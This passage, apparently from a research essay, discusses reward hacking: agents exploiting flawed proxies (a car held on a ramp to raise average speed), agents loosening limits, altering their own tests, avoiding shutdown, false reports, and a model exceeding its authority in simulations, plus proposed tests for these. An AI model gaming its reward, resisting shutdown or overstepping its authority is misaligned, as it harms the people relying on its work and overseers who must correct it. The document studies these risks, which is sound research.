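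In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short journeys but the proxy measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a busy road, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose nine cars travel at 25 metres per second if a tenth merges at 20, and at 30 if the tenth stays on the ramp. Stopping the tenth car means its passengers never arrive, but it raises the average speed from 24.5 to 27 metres per second.

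One would expect a sudden drop if an exploit takes skill. The exploit yields no reward and does not affect the results until a network can carry it out. Training then reinforces the exploit immediately. Extrapolating from smaller models would miss the drop.

Greater capability didn't always make results worse. In the video game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while firing as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and so scored more points, the true reward. These agents were tiny by current standards, and researchers had chosen the rewards for their flaws, so five in nine is not an estimate of the rate in commercial training. But the experiments show that a proxy can look harmless for one model and fail for a slightly larger one.

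### Do trained models pursue reward?

Most of these theorems describe the policy that maximises a fixed reward, and a trained model may not behave like that policy. Reward determines how the model's weights change during training, but the model need not represent reward as a goal. A coding agent might learn habits that happened to pass tests, or it might learn to work out what the scoring program measures and aim for that. Marklund and colleagues accept that models with frozen weights don't explicitly optimise an objective after deployment, but leave open when such models might behave as if they did.

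The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. An agent with habits should repeat tricks that resemble the ones it learned, whereas an agent that aims for a high score would look for any route to it. The catastrophe theorem assumes a search through everything the agent could bring about, so it applies only to something like the second kind of agent. But an agent with a habit of loosening any limit that blocks it could also do damage, such as causing a blackout, even if it has no internal representation of reward.

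Current evidence fits both accounts. Frontier models that search for hidden tests may be repeating a habit from training or trying to raise a score. Neither explanation requires a goal that lasts beyond the task.

Thorstad adds that language models already understand much of what people value. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also notes that the standard examples of learned goals going wrong come from simple systems, such as an agent that collected keys but ignored the chests they opened.

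This is a good reply to the idea that a capable system would misread instructions by taking them too literally. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because a model's answer to a moral question in chat needn't predict what it does after long training on a flawed score. A coding agent, for example, may know a great deal about human values, but if its reward counts only passed tests, the reward reflects almost none of that knowledge, and further training could still weaken the knowledge's influence on what the agent does.

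Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether more capable models behave worse. Some of the strongest public models cheat least in Gray Swan's tests, and false reports fell across several generations of Claude. Developers have also corrected visible failures quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. But GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authority in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, which weakens the case for relying on correction, because correction works only if someone notices the problem in time.

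The most capable models may not be public. If a developer's staff warned that an unreleased model was hard to control, the warning would deserve weight because they would have seen a system that outsiders can't examine. But it wouldn't confirm any of the theorems, because the difficulty could come from a flawed reward, learned habits or weak safeguards.

### What can researchers test now?

Developers can look for capability thresholds while the consequences are still minor. They could train increasingly large models on the same flawed reward in a simulator, use the smaller models to predict the next model's true reward, and record how often the prediction fails. Pan and colleagues propose a related test, in which a detector has to flag misbehaving policies by comparing them with a trusted policy of moderate ability, without raising too many false alarms.

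The information theorem also predicts how the amount of feedback needed for safe behaviour grows. Researchers could test this in a simulated task with a known true reward by lowering the attainability of outcomes from one in ten to one in 1,000. If outcomes were unrelated, the feedback needed should grow about a hundredfold. If it grew much less, the reward model would be generalising in a way that the first theorem excludes.

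Researchers could test how often agents avoid shutdown by training them on randomly assigned rewards and varying how many options shutdown removes. Optimal agents should avoid shutdown half the time when there is one alternative and 90% of the time when there are nine. Repeating the test with rewards learned from human comparisons would show how much developers' choices reduce this tendency.

Researchers could test for reward pursuit by giving an agent a clear request and a file showing that the scoring program measures something else. The kind of score would have to be new to the agent, so that if it abandoned the request in order to raise the score, habits from training couldn't fully explain its behaviour. Developers could run this test on each new model before letting it work unsupervised, though a model that recognised the test might behave differently once deployed.

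Simulations can't settle what an agent would do with abilities that no existing model has. A weaker model's good behavior doesn't rule out exploits that only a more skilled model could carry out. But a developer could give a weaker model the missing ability inside a simulator, such as a working way to alter its own tests, and see whether the model learns to use it during training.
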